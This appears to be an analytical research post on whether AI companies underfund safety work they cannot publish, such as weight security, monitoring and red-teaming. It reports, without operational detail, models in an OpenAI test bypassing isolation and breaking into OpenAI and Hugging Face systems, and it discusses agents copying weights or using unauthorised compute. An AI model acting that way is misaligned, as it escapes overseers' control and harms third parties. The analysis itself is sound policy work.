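# Is AI safety work that cannot be published neglected?

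## What safety work do AI companies keep out of sight, and why?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people to keep those models from doing harm. Some of this work is public. They write research papers about how models behave, and they release safety test results with each new model. Much of the rest is hidden safety work, which means work whose details a company cannot or will not publish. Engineers guard the files that hold the model, analysts review suspicious use, and staff attack their own company's safeguards to try to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

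Besides improving safety, published work earns a company public credit, meaning the reputation, customers, recruits or political goodwill it gains when outsiders see the work. Hidden work earns less of this credit, so it might get less money and fewer staff than it deserves. Whether it does depends on what the work is, why companies keep quiet about it, and what "deserves" means.

Most of the safety work that AI companies keep out of sight falls into five categories: weight security, production monitoring, incident response, internal red-teaming and evaluation maintenance. In practice, these overlap. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes an example. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced to show the full risk, the company's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's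 research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode created work for the people responsible for testing, monitoring, network security and incident response.

### Guarding the weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want them more than anything else a company owns. They are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the data, the computing power and the refinements in method. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which then cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also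 remove the model's trained-in refusals. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars.

RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. The countermeasures they list give a fair picture of a security team's weekly work. Staff release software updates and follow up with colleagues who haven't installed them. They track every copy of the weights on the network, review access logs, and grant or refuse requests for access. They vet suppliers, run drills to catch careless employees, and search the premises for planted devices (a $180 USB cable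 can give an attacker full remote control of a machine). They also set up honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders. Very little of this work is research, and most of it is repeated every week.

How much security a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level could likely stop. The sizes in the table come from the earlier study's definitions of attackers, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

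| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
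| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is public |

The levels are cumulative, and each is harder to reach than the last. SL1 and SL2 mostly require applying well-known measures everywhere without gaps. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL4 a company has to accept slower and less convenient work. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone, and probably unattainable without help from national security agencies. The study's lead author has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the institute IFP.

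Some caution about the upper rungs is in order. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. About SL4 and SL5 they disagreed at the root: some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. "SL4" is a firm description of an attacker and a much less firm description of what stops him. (The newer RAND study uses WSL1 to WSL5 for the same scale, to tell it apart from a parallel one for research know-how.)

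A full account of a company's defences would show an attacker what is checked and how often. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". But a company could name the security level it aims for, the government standards it meets, the size of its security team, and whether outside testers have tried to break in and how recently. Little of that seems likely to help an attacker. Even so, companies have tended not to state their security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said before giving an estimate that the matter is "not publicly stated anywhere".

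### Watching models in use

Production monitoring means watching models for misuse and misbehaviour while customers or staff use them. Automated filters score the traffic and flag a small part of it. People then read what was flagged, judge whether, for example, a chemistry question came from a student or from someone planning harm, suspend accounts, and retune the filters when they raise too many false alarms. The work takes computing power as well as staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

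Some of this safety work covers models used by a company's own staff, as well as those used by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists internal use and public release under separate headings, and includes close monitoring of model behaviour under internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR in January 2025, had already argued for monitoring internal use. An employee could misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows exists. An AI agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. Tests that a company runs just before release come too late to catch either.

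If a company published its filters' rules, people would learn how to evade them, and if it published flagged conversations, it would expose its customers. Summary data, such as the share of traffic monitored, the number of accounts suspended, the broad types of abuse and the time before a human reviews an alarm, would show readers something about the company's effort but almost nothing about how to evade its monitoring.

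### Responding to incidents

When an incident occurs, staff contain the damage, reconstruct events from logs, replace stolen passwords and keys, notify others who were affected, and work out what to change. Most weeks there is no incident, but the company still pays to be ready for one, and this is a large part of what incident response costs. RAND already expects written protocols, set-aside funding and qualified people on hand at all times at security level 2 (SL2).

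The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* make investigations of misalignment incidents (cases where a model acted against its developers' intentions) a formal part of the company's safety documentation, alongside technical safeguards and operating practices. Earlier the same month, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

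An account of a break-in is dangerous to publish while attackers can still exploit the same vulnerability, but much less so once engineers have fixed it. Some details stay private permanently, such as the names of employees and the layout of another company's network. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face episode suggests how much a company can still disclose. OpenAI named Hugging Face, described the failure in general terms, and added that nobody had instructed the agents to target the company, all without giving a usable method.

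### Attacking one's own systems

Internal red-teamers look for phrasings that get their employer's models to help with something they should refuse, ways past the filters, and ways to reach the weights. RAND recommends that routine exercises at security level 4 (SL4) include both manual and automated attempts to steal the weights. From SL3 upward, it also recommends a well-funded outside team with access to designs and code.

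Searching a model for weaknesses, when it succeeds, produces a list of attacks that work. Researchers can usually separate the results of other hidden safety work from the dangerous details, but these results are themselves dangerous, and occasionally a paper's title alone would reveal the attack. A weakness in one company's model may also exist in a rival's, so publication may not be safe even after the company fixes its own model.

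A company could still report the hours its red team spent, the number of flaws it found at each level of severity, and how long each flaw took to fix. These figures are safe to publish but hard to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether forty serious flaws reflect skilled testers or weak safeguards.

### Keeping the tests in working order

Companies judge whether a model is dangerous by testing it, for instance with questions about pathogens or with simulated networks to break into. These tests need upkeep. Questions leak onto the internet and the next model trains on them, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. A software update can break a simulated network and make a capable model fail. Some answer keys turn out to contain mistakes. Models also improve until all of them pass, and the test no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Evaluation maintenance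 means noticing these problems, repairing or replacing the tests, and keeping the new ones secret. This work is likely to grow if companies follow METR's advice to test before wide internal use as well as before release, because they would have to run the tests more often and on less finished models.

Test questions are the clearest case for secrecy, because publishing them makes them useless. They are also the one case where publication can do harm without anyone acting maliciously. Companies can still publish the subjects covered, the number of questions, human experts' scores, the date the test was last overhauled, and old questions once they are retired.

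### Four reasons for silence

One reason companies keep safety work secret is that publishing it would help an attacker or spoil a test. All five kinds of work include examples of this, and critics of company secrecy mostly accept them. METR, which wants far more openness, concedes that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security" and compares the problem to newly discovered software flaws, which responsible finders do not announce immediately. The comparison supports delay and some vagueness, but not silence about whether a company does the work at all.

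Secrecy about how models are trained can also extend to safety work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect the techniques behind AI progress, rather than the model weights. Their experts worried most about people, who can carry a valuable idea out of the company in a brief conversation or a conference talk. The strictest levels of protection would restrict researchers' travel and communication. A safety researcher who knows how the company trains its models would presumably face the same restrictions, even if her own results were harmless.

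Companies also keep some safety work out of sight because privacy and law mean they are not free to disclose it. Monitoring logs contain customers' conversations, and programmes against insider threats produce files on employees. The state also becomes involved at SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, where the benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. But the law also pushes companies to disclose some of their work. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety and security practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while noting that its main safety policy also covers internal practices that go beyond those requirements.

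The two remaining reasons are discussed less. The work may be too routine to be worth writing up, or the company may want to keep an advantage or avoid embarrassment. The fullest treatment of both is a 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author was then in a training programme for AI safety researchers. He or she is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and calls the post "speculative in places".

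According to the post, most unpublished safety research probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Good papers take a lot of effort, companies set a high bar to protect their reputations, and staff under pressure to ship apply results internally long before anyone writes them up. Engineering that builds on published methods also doesn't feel like a contribution, even when many small improvements add up. A senior Anthropic researcher told the post's author that staff are "generally very free to publish" but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the post, saw many people there working on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and wrote that "most of the work which is done isn't published".

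The more cynical explanation is what the author calls safety hoarding. Managers might keep a technique secret so that theirs is the only company corporate customers regard as safe, or so that it is ready before rivals when regulation tightens. They might withhold a technique that works but costs too much to use, because people would ask why the company doesn't use it. They might also hold back a paper that describes a problem without a solution, because it would make the company look bad.

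The evidence that AI companies hoard safety research is anecdotal and mixed. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a growing number of obstacles to publication, especially for work on problems without solutions. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still worked there, wrote that most such research does get published, though he said he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers at Google DeepMind, but it applies to generative AI research in general. The clearest evidence comes from another industry, self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at self-driving car companies in 2025 and found that the companies saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge, so they held back crash data.

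In a comment under *On closed-door AI safety research*, a reader argues that customers pay for a product that does not embarrass them, but have little reason to pay one supplier extra for a slightly lower risk of a global catastrophe whose harm would fall mostly on other people. This seems to me the best objection to the claim that companies hoard safety research.

If that is right, companies benefit from keeping a safety technique secret only when it also prevents everyday failures. The author replied that everyday failures are hard to separate from more serious ones, since a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is both a warning sign of something worse and an ordinary business cost.

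The post covers research and deliberately excludes obviously dangerous findings, such as working attacks on safeguards. Operational work, such as patching laptops, fills most of a security or monitoring team's week. This work is probably more likely than research to go unpublished simply because it is routine.

The reasons for secrecy also have different implications for funding. A company probably values the work it hides for competitive advantage, so that work is unlikely to be neglected. Fear of embarrassment is more worrying, because a manager who dreads a finding may prefer that nobody look for it. When publishing would be dangerous or illegal, a company could do the work very well and still have trouble getting credit for it.

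### Three yardsticks of neglect

"Neglected" can mean at least three things, and a company can neglect safety work in one sense but not the others. Suppose one more security engineer costs $1 million a year.

By the public-interest standard, hidden safety work is neglected if companies do less of it than society would want. Suppose an engineer costs $1 million and would prevent an expected $600,000 of losses to the company and $3 million of losses to everyone else. Society would want the company to hire the engineer, but the company would lose $400,000 by doing so. The $3 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. METR also uses "externality" for the risks that a company creates merely by possessing a powerful model.

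By the self-interest standard, the work is neglected if it gets less than the company's own interest warrants. If hiring the engineer would save the company $1.5 million and managers still don't hire, perhaps because nobody notices the break-ins that don't happen, they are making a mistake that hurts the company itself. Better information inside the company could fix it without regulation.

By the standard of parity, safety work that cannot be published is neglected if it gets fewer resources than publishable safety work of equal value. For example, a company with money for one hire might choose between two candidates who would prevent the same amount of harm, and pick the one who will write papers because papers attract recruits.

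Ladish's talk shows why the distinction between public interest and self-interest matters. He thought that companies' existing incentives might lead them to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If he is right, a company that stops at SL4 serves its own interest well but the public's badly, and stopping at SL2 falls short even of the company's own interest.

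Only the parity yardstick isolates the effect of public credit. Companies may well spend too little on all safety work, including papers, in which case weak protection of model weights would not show that secrecy leads to neglect. METR came close to a parity claim when it called internal monitoring and weight security, among other policies, "much more neglected" than testing before release. But its list also included transparency, which is not hidden work, and it did not try to compare the value of what each policy achieves.

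Parity is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the usual evidence leaves out unpublished work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted published papers and found that only 4% of those from corporate AI labs dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of academic papers. It concluded that the labs "severely neglect" risks that arise once models are in use. But its count would miss the work of a company that had two hundred people monitoring models in production and published nothing about it.

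## Why would work without public credit be underfunded?

A company that employs two hundred people to monitor its models but publishes nothing about their work gets no public credit for it, yet it might still employ as many as it should. The missing credit would lead to underfunding only if it affected the budget, and economists have described two ways this could happen. Managers and staff may shift towards work that outsiders reward, which is called the multitask problem. Customers may refuse to pay for protection they cannot judge, which is called the "lemons" problem. Externalities also weaken a company's reasons to act, but they do so whether or not outsiders can see the work.

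### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes its main example from a dispute about schools. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would then neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and that a flat salary would be better. The standard theory of the time favoured the reformers, but Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which the opponents can be right.

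The model has an employer and a worker. The worker divides effort among several tasks, and each additional hour costs him more than the last. The employer gets the benefit but cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of it for each task, and for some tasks the noise is so great that the measure is useless. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus, which is a rate α multiplied by measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, and a noisy measure makes the bonus a gamble, so the employer has to compensate him for it. With one measured task, the two of them together gain

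B − C − ½rα²σ²

where B is the benefit of the work, C the worker's cost of effort, r his dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise. The employer chooses α to make this sum as large as possible, knowing that the worker will respond in his own interest.

If the worker also has a task that nobody can measure, the best bonus rate on the measured task becomes proportional to B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The employer therefore has to subtract the value of the work that the bonus displaces. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of better teaching, and better teaching is worth more than twice as much per hour, the school should pay no bonus at all, however accurate the test.

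Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this with a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful and gives good advice, and without care the job is worth nothing. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours without any bonus, and for a flat fee he will divide them however the homeowner asks. She should not offer even a small bonus for punctuality, because every hour of care would then cost him money and he would spend all his hours on punctuality.

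An AI company is a little like the builder, and outsiders are like the homeowner. The company does some hidden safety work unprompted because a break-in would hurt it too, but published work also earns it public credit. Individual researchers probably have a similar incentive, since their next job may depend on what they have published. The company's case is harder to fix because the homeowner can decide to offer no bonus, but nobody controls how much public credit work earns. Readers, job applicants and politicians each give credit separately for whatever they happen to see.

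Public report cards for nursing homes in the United States provide a real test of publicity as a reward. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative introduced report cards that covered only some aspects of care, and demand for places began to respond to the published scores. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the report cards were introduced, quality improved on the reported aspects and got worse on the unreported ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources behind good care, so they seem to have redirected effort rather than reduced it, as the multitask model predicts.

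In another study, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to the report cards as strongly as for-profit ones did, with the same decline in the less visible aspects of care. A safety mission may therefore protect an AI company's hidden work less than one would hope. The parallel is loose, because nursing homes had a short official list of scores to aim at, while public credit for AI safety is much vaguer.

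### Ten people, two kinds of work

The nursing home evidence shows that effort moves, but not how much harm this does. An invented example gives a rough sense of that harm. A company has ten safety staff. If h of them do hidden work and p do publishable work, they cut its risk by 60√h + 40√p units. The square roots mean that each additional person on either kind of work achieves less than the one before. Hidden work has the larger coefficient because the example assumes it matters somewhat more.

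The best split puts 6.9 people on hidden work and 3.1 on publishable work (some divide their week between the two). One more person would then add about 11 units on either side. Suppose publicity leads managers to count published work twice, so they choose the split that maximises 60√h + 80√p. Finally, suppose an audit, meaning a check by an independent party with inside access, earns hidden work 50% more credit, so managers maximise 90√h + 80√p.

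| What managers count | Staff on hidden work | Staff on publishable work | Actual cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | 6.9 | 3.1 | 228 |
| Published work twice | 3.6 | 6.4 | 215 |
| Published work twice, hidden work one and a half times | 5.6 | 4.4 | 226 |

Credit for publishing draws almost half the staff away from hidden work, but the total risk reduction falls by only 13 units, or less than 6%. The loss is small because the people who move still do useful work, and the first few people on hidden work, who achieve the most, stay. The audit restores 11 of the 13 units, even though it gives much less credit than publishing does.

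When managers count published work twice, one more person on hidden work would cut risk by about 15 units, while one more on publishable work would cut it by less than 8. By the standard of parity, hidden work is clearly neglected, even though the company is nearly as safe as ten people could make it. A fair split of those ten people would make the company only slightly safer, but the difference in what one more person would achieve is useful for deciding where to put the next million dollars.

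The numbers 60 and 40 in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Managers in the example also know exactly what each kind of work achieves, which is more than real managers know. The loss would be larger if publicity had a stronger pull on managers. If they counted published work five times over, less than one person would be left on hidden work and the total would drop to 176.

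The example also adds the effects of the two kinds of work, so a company with nobody on hidden work would still cut its risk by 126 units. That may overstate how much published work protects on its own. Once a thief has stripped the safety training out of a stolen model, the published research behind that training protects nobody from him. In such cases, multiplying the two effects would be closer to the truth than adding them, and a company with nobody on hidden work would have no protection. As in the builder's case, everything else depends on the unmeasured task.

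Assuming a fixed staff of ten may also make publicity look worse than it is, because public credit might persuade managers to fund safety work they would otherwise skip. Twelve people split in the same distorted proportions would cut risk by a total of 236, more than ten people divided perfectly, though only 4.3 of the twelve would be doing hidden work.

Rivals can read a published paper and use it, while most hidden work stays inside the company, but the multitask argument also assumes that published work helps only the company that publishes it. If a published result does as much good elsewhere as it does for its publisher, its true value is 80√p, and the split that looked distorted is exactly right for the world. Public credit would then be useful because it would reward companies for benefits they give to others. This seems to be the most serious objection to the multitask argument. It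 applies well to research on how to train safer models, but hardly at all to papers whose main use is to attract recruits.

The audit row holds only if credit follows the work done all year. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nursing homes improved strongly for a central inspection and that nearly all of the improvement vanished as soon as the inspectors had finished. The ratings still predicted which homes were better, but they did not accurately reflect quality on ordinary days.

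Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy needs no auditor. If an employer can separate the tasks, it should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weak rewards, so that neither is tempted to neglect one task for the other. An AI company can do this by creating a separate security department, where engineers don't lose promotions to colleagues with more papers. But someone still has to divide the money between departments, and public credit can influence that decision just as easily.

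The two kinds of work may also help each other. A researcher who publishes a better way to detect misuse makes the monitoring team's job easier. C₁₂ then becomes negative in the bonus formula, and rewarding the visible task increases effort on the invisible one. The strength of the multitask problem at AI companies therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and computing power. They compete for the time of staff who could do either, but not for the time of a data centre guard.

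### Customers who cannot judge what they are buying

Even if managers weigh both kinds of work fairly, hidden work can be underfunded because customers won't pay for it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the mechanism using used cars, and *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies it to computer security.

In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who assumes even odds of getting either kind offers $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are offered for sale. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

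Akerlof showed that when buyers can't judge the quality of used cars, the market can collapse. In his example, the cars range evenly in quality from worthless upwards, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price p within the range, only owners who value their car below p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth half of p to its owner and three quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for that, so no cars sell, although every sale could have left both sides better off.

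Something similar could happen to an AI company that sells access to its models. Suppose a bank would pay a supplier an extra $1 million a year if it were sure the supplier guarded its conversations, and guarding them costs $600,000 a year. Every supplier promises to do it. If the bank believes that only half of them keep the promise, it will pay at most $500,000 extra. An honest supplier then loses $100,000 a year and has reason to stop guarding the conversations, even though the bank would have paid enough to cover the cost.

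Unlike a used-car seller, whose car has a fixed quality, a company can choose how well to protect its customers. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models this choice. Firms compete for clients by setting fees and spending on security. An attacker then decides how hard to strike, having already chosen whom to hurt. He can steal from the clients or use something like ransomware, which blocks a firm's own systems until it pays.

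When clients cannot see what a firm spends on protection, the attacker targets only the clients. The firm would protect itself even if nobody saw the spending, but it has no reason to pay for protecting clients who can't tell whether it has done so. Clients who can see the spending pay for it through higher fees, and the firm invests the efficient amount. Some attacks still succeed, because stopping every one would cost more than it saved.

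Ahnert and colleagues also considered security ratings, which firms can buy from specialist companies such as BitSight and UpGuard to prove their efforts. In the model, the option to buy a rating improves security indirectly. If an attacker targeted only clients, firms would invest heavily and buy ratings to prove it. The attacker therefore spreads the damage between firms and clients, and firms invest more to protect themselves. Security still falls short of the efficient level, which two kinds of regulation can reach: a minimum level of investment that is visibly in force, or a rule that firms must bear their clients' losses.

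The liability rule works even though clients still see nothing, and cash machines give some evidence for it. Anderson describes how American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud caught up with them. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent it better. (This is also a reason not to read too much into the size of anyone's security budget.)

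The lemons argument depends on sellers knowing how good their own product is. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes that this holds in security and proposes a "Market for Silver Bullets", in which sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. It cites a survey by the consultancy Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its own defences as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

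If managers at AI companies also don't know whether their monitoring works, they cannot send customers an honest signal about it, and they may misjudge its value to the company. An auditor would then have to find out whether the monitoring works, rather than just vouch for what the company already knows. That is harder but would be more valuable, because both the company and its customers would learn from it.

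Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as market defences against lemons. A brand works because disappointed customers don't come back, but they have to notice the failure first. They are likely to notice when a chatbot embarrasses them. They are much less likely to notice a theft that a good security team would have prevented, or a leak that nobody traces to its source. A careful company also partly protects its rivals' sales, because some customers will distrust all AI models if one company's model does something alarming.

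### Harm that falls on strangers

In the model by Ahnert and colleagues, the direct losses from an attack fall on the firm or its clients, which is why openness about security can solve so much of the problem there. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, however, might use them against people who have never dealt with the company. Those people pay the company nothing, and showing them its security arrangements would not change that.

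Anderson cites an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. They can be fully informed and still choose this rationally. More generally, the US Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities can make it rational for private companies to invest too little in security.

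The standard way to calculate what a company should spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company faces a chance v of a loss L. Spending an amount z on security lowers the chance to S, with each extra dollar doing less than the one before. The company's net gain is

(v − S)L − z

and it should stop spending when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to the remaining chance, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. Often it is far lower. A company with a 10% chance of losing $2 billion has an expected loss of $200 million, so it should spend at most about $74 million on prevention.

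Diminishing returns explain why the company should spend so little against a $200 million risk. Suppose, in line with one of these formulas, that the first $50 million cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5%, and another $50 million cuts it to 3.3%. The first $50 million reduces expected losses by $100 million, but the second reduces them by only $33 million. The best budget is exactly $50 million, a quarter of the expected loss.

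Now suppose that a theft would also cost other people $18 billion. The company's calculation doesn't change, because L is only its own loss. If L were the total loss of $20 billion, the same formula would give a best budget of about $266 million, which would bring the chance of theft below 2%. The company therefore spends less than a fifth of what would be best for society as a whole, even though it has perfect knowledge, competent managers and no bias towards publishable work.

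Gordon and Loeb left open whether their well-known 37% figure holds beyond their two families, and it does not always hold. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) starts with a threat that enough money can remove completely. It shows that the best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss within the original assumptions, and 100% without one technical requirement about how smoothly the chance of a breach declines. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples that depart further from the original model.

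So the ceiling on spending for the company in the example might be $100 million, or nearly $200 million, instead of $74 million. It cannot be more than $200 million, the company's own expected loss, because spending more than that to avoid the loss would leave the company worse off. Strangers' expected loss of $1.8 billion doesn't raise this limit, which holds in every version of the model and is enough for the argument here.

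The dollar figures are less reliable than the logic. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because their model assumes a company that cares only about average outcomes, while people facing ruin will pay extra for certainty. A $2 billion loss could well ruin some companies, and those companies would spend more on security than the formula implies. The model also assumes that spending can rise a dollar at a time, but RAND's higher security levels require whole new layers of defence. A company may therefore stay at its current level because moving to the next would cost more than it would save.

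### What credit can repair

If outsiders could see all of a company's safety work without any attacker learning from it, managers would have no reason to favour papers over patches, and the bank could pay for real protection. The multitask and lemons problems both come from what outsiders cannot see, so credit that reflects hidden work can fix or at least reduce them. But the company guarding its weights would still stop spending at $50 million.

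Public credit corrects an externality only to the extent that it rewards the company for making other people safer. In the theft example, reducing the chance of theft by one percentage point saves the company $20 million and everyone else $180 million. To close the gap, customers, recruits and politicians would have to reward each point with something worth $180 million to the company, nine times what the company itself saves. Some reward is plausible, because people choose employers partly on moral grounds and politicians answer to the strangers who would suffer, but reputation alone seems unlikely to be worth that much.

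Required standards and liability change a company's incentives, so they can work even when the work earns no public credit. But liability is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and the worst harms from a stolen model could exceed that.

The mechanisms also affect some kinds of hidden work more than others. Weight security probably suffers most from the externality, so a trusted audit might raise its budget by less than supporters of audits expect. The lemons problem better describes the protection of customers' conversations, because the people at risk are already paying the company and would pay more for protection they could verify. Evaluation maintenance competes with publishable research, since someone who can repair an old test can usually design a new one and write a paper about it. The multitask problem should therefore be worst in maintenance, and a modest amount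 of credit might draw more people into it than into the other kinds of work.

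## What do budgets, staffing and publications show?

Testing these predictions would require figures for each company's safety staff and spending, broken down by task, over several years. None of the leading AI companies seems to publish these figures. Outsiders have a few staff counts, some estimates of security levels, one company's accounts, one week of computing figures and many research papers. Most of this evidence concerns weight security. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, which gives some idea of the incident response workload but not of the staffing.

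### Security staff

In 2022 Anthropic had two security staff, both part-time. One was Jeffrey Ladish, who gave the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By then, he said, the team had a few dozen people under a manager with long experience at Google, and the company planned to double it soon. Ladish had left in 2022, so he was relying on what he knew from outside. A company can evidently build up hidden work quickly. But almost any team would look large compared with two part-time staff, and the growth doesn't show whether a few dozen people were enough.

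The newest counts cover only jobs dealing with insider threats, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who steal or leak secrets. They come from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, as reported in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic recruited for 9 such jobs in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026. OpenAI recruited for 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026.

Pay has risen too. In early 2024 OpenAI offered up to $275,000 a year for insider-risk investigators with three years' experience. It now offers up to $500,000 plus shares for a senior version of the job, which requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Both companies also recruit from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Even so, a former Secret Service agent cited by Huxiu thinks the companies cannot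 find enough people.

Managers who pay this much are not ignoring the work, but some of it protects the company more than the public. Insider-threat staff also look for ordinary leaks of business secrets, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. The recruitment figures are therefore better evidence that companies protect their own interests than that they protect the public's.

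The sums are also small for companies of this size. If all 33 of Anthropic's 2026 recruits earned $500,000 a year, their salaries would total $16.5 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $16.5 million in a little over two hours.

Recruitment for these jobs more than doubled in a year, but revenue probably grew faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that revenue rose 45% in that quarter alone, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. A security team has to keep up with the number of employees, suppliers and copies of the model rather than with sales, but those have presumably multiplied as well.

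### Security levels, now and planned

RAND's security levels come closer than staff counts to measuring the result of security work rather than the effort. In 2024 Ladish's "informed guess" was that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The latest estimates are only slightly higher. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, which is enough to stop crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government (recounted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were not fully at SL3.

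*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, similarly puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but says Anthropic has some measures from the next level, SL4. Anthropic allows machines to run only approved programs and limits how fast data can leave the network, which would slow the theft of model weights because they are very large files. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires it in the hardware.

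Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the December assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, because outside assessors miss hidden weaknesses as well as hidden defences. If Anthropic does have strong hidden defences, its spending on them did not improve its rating.

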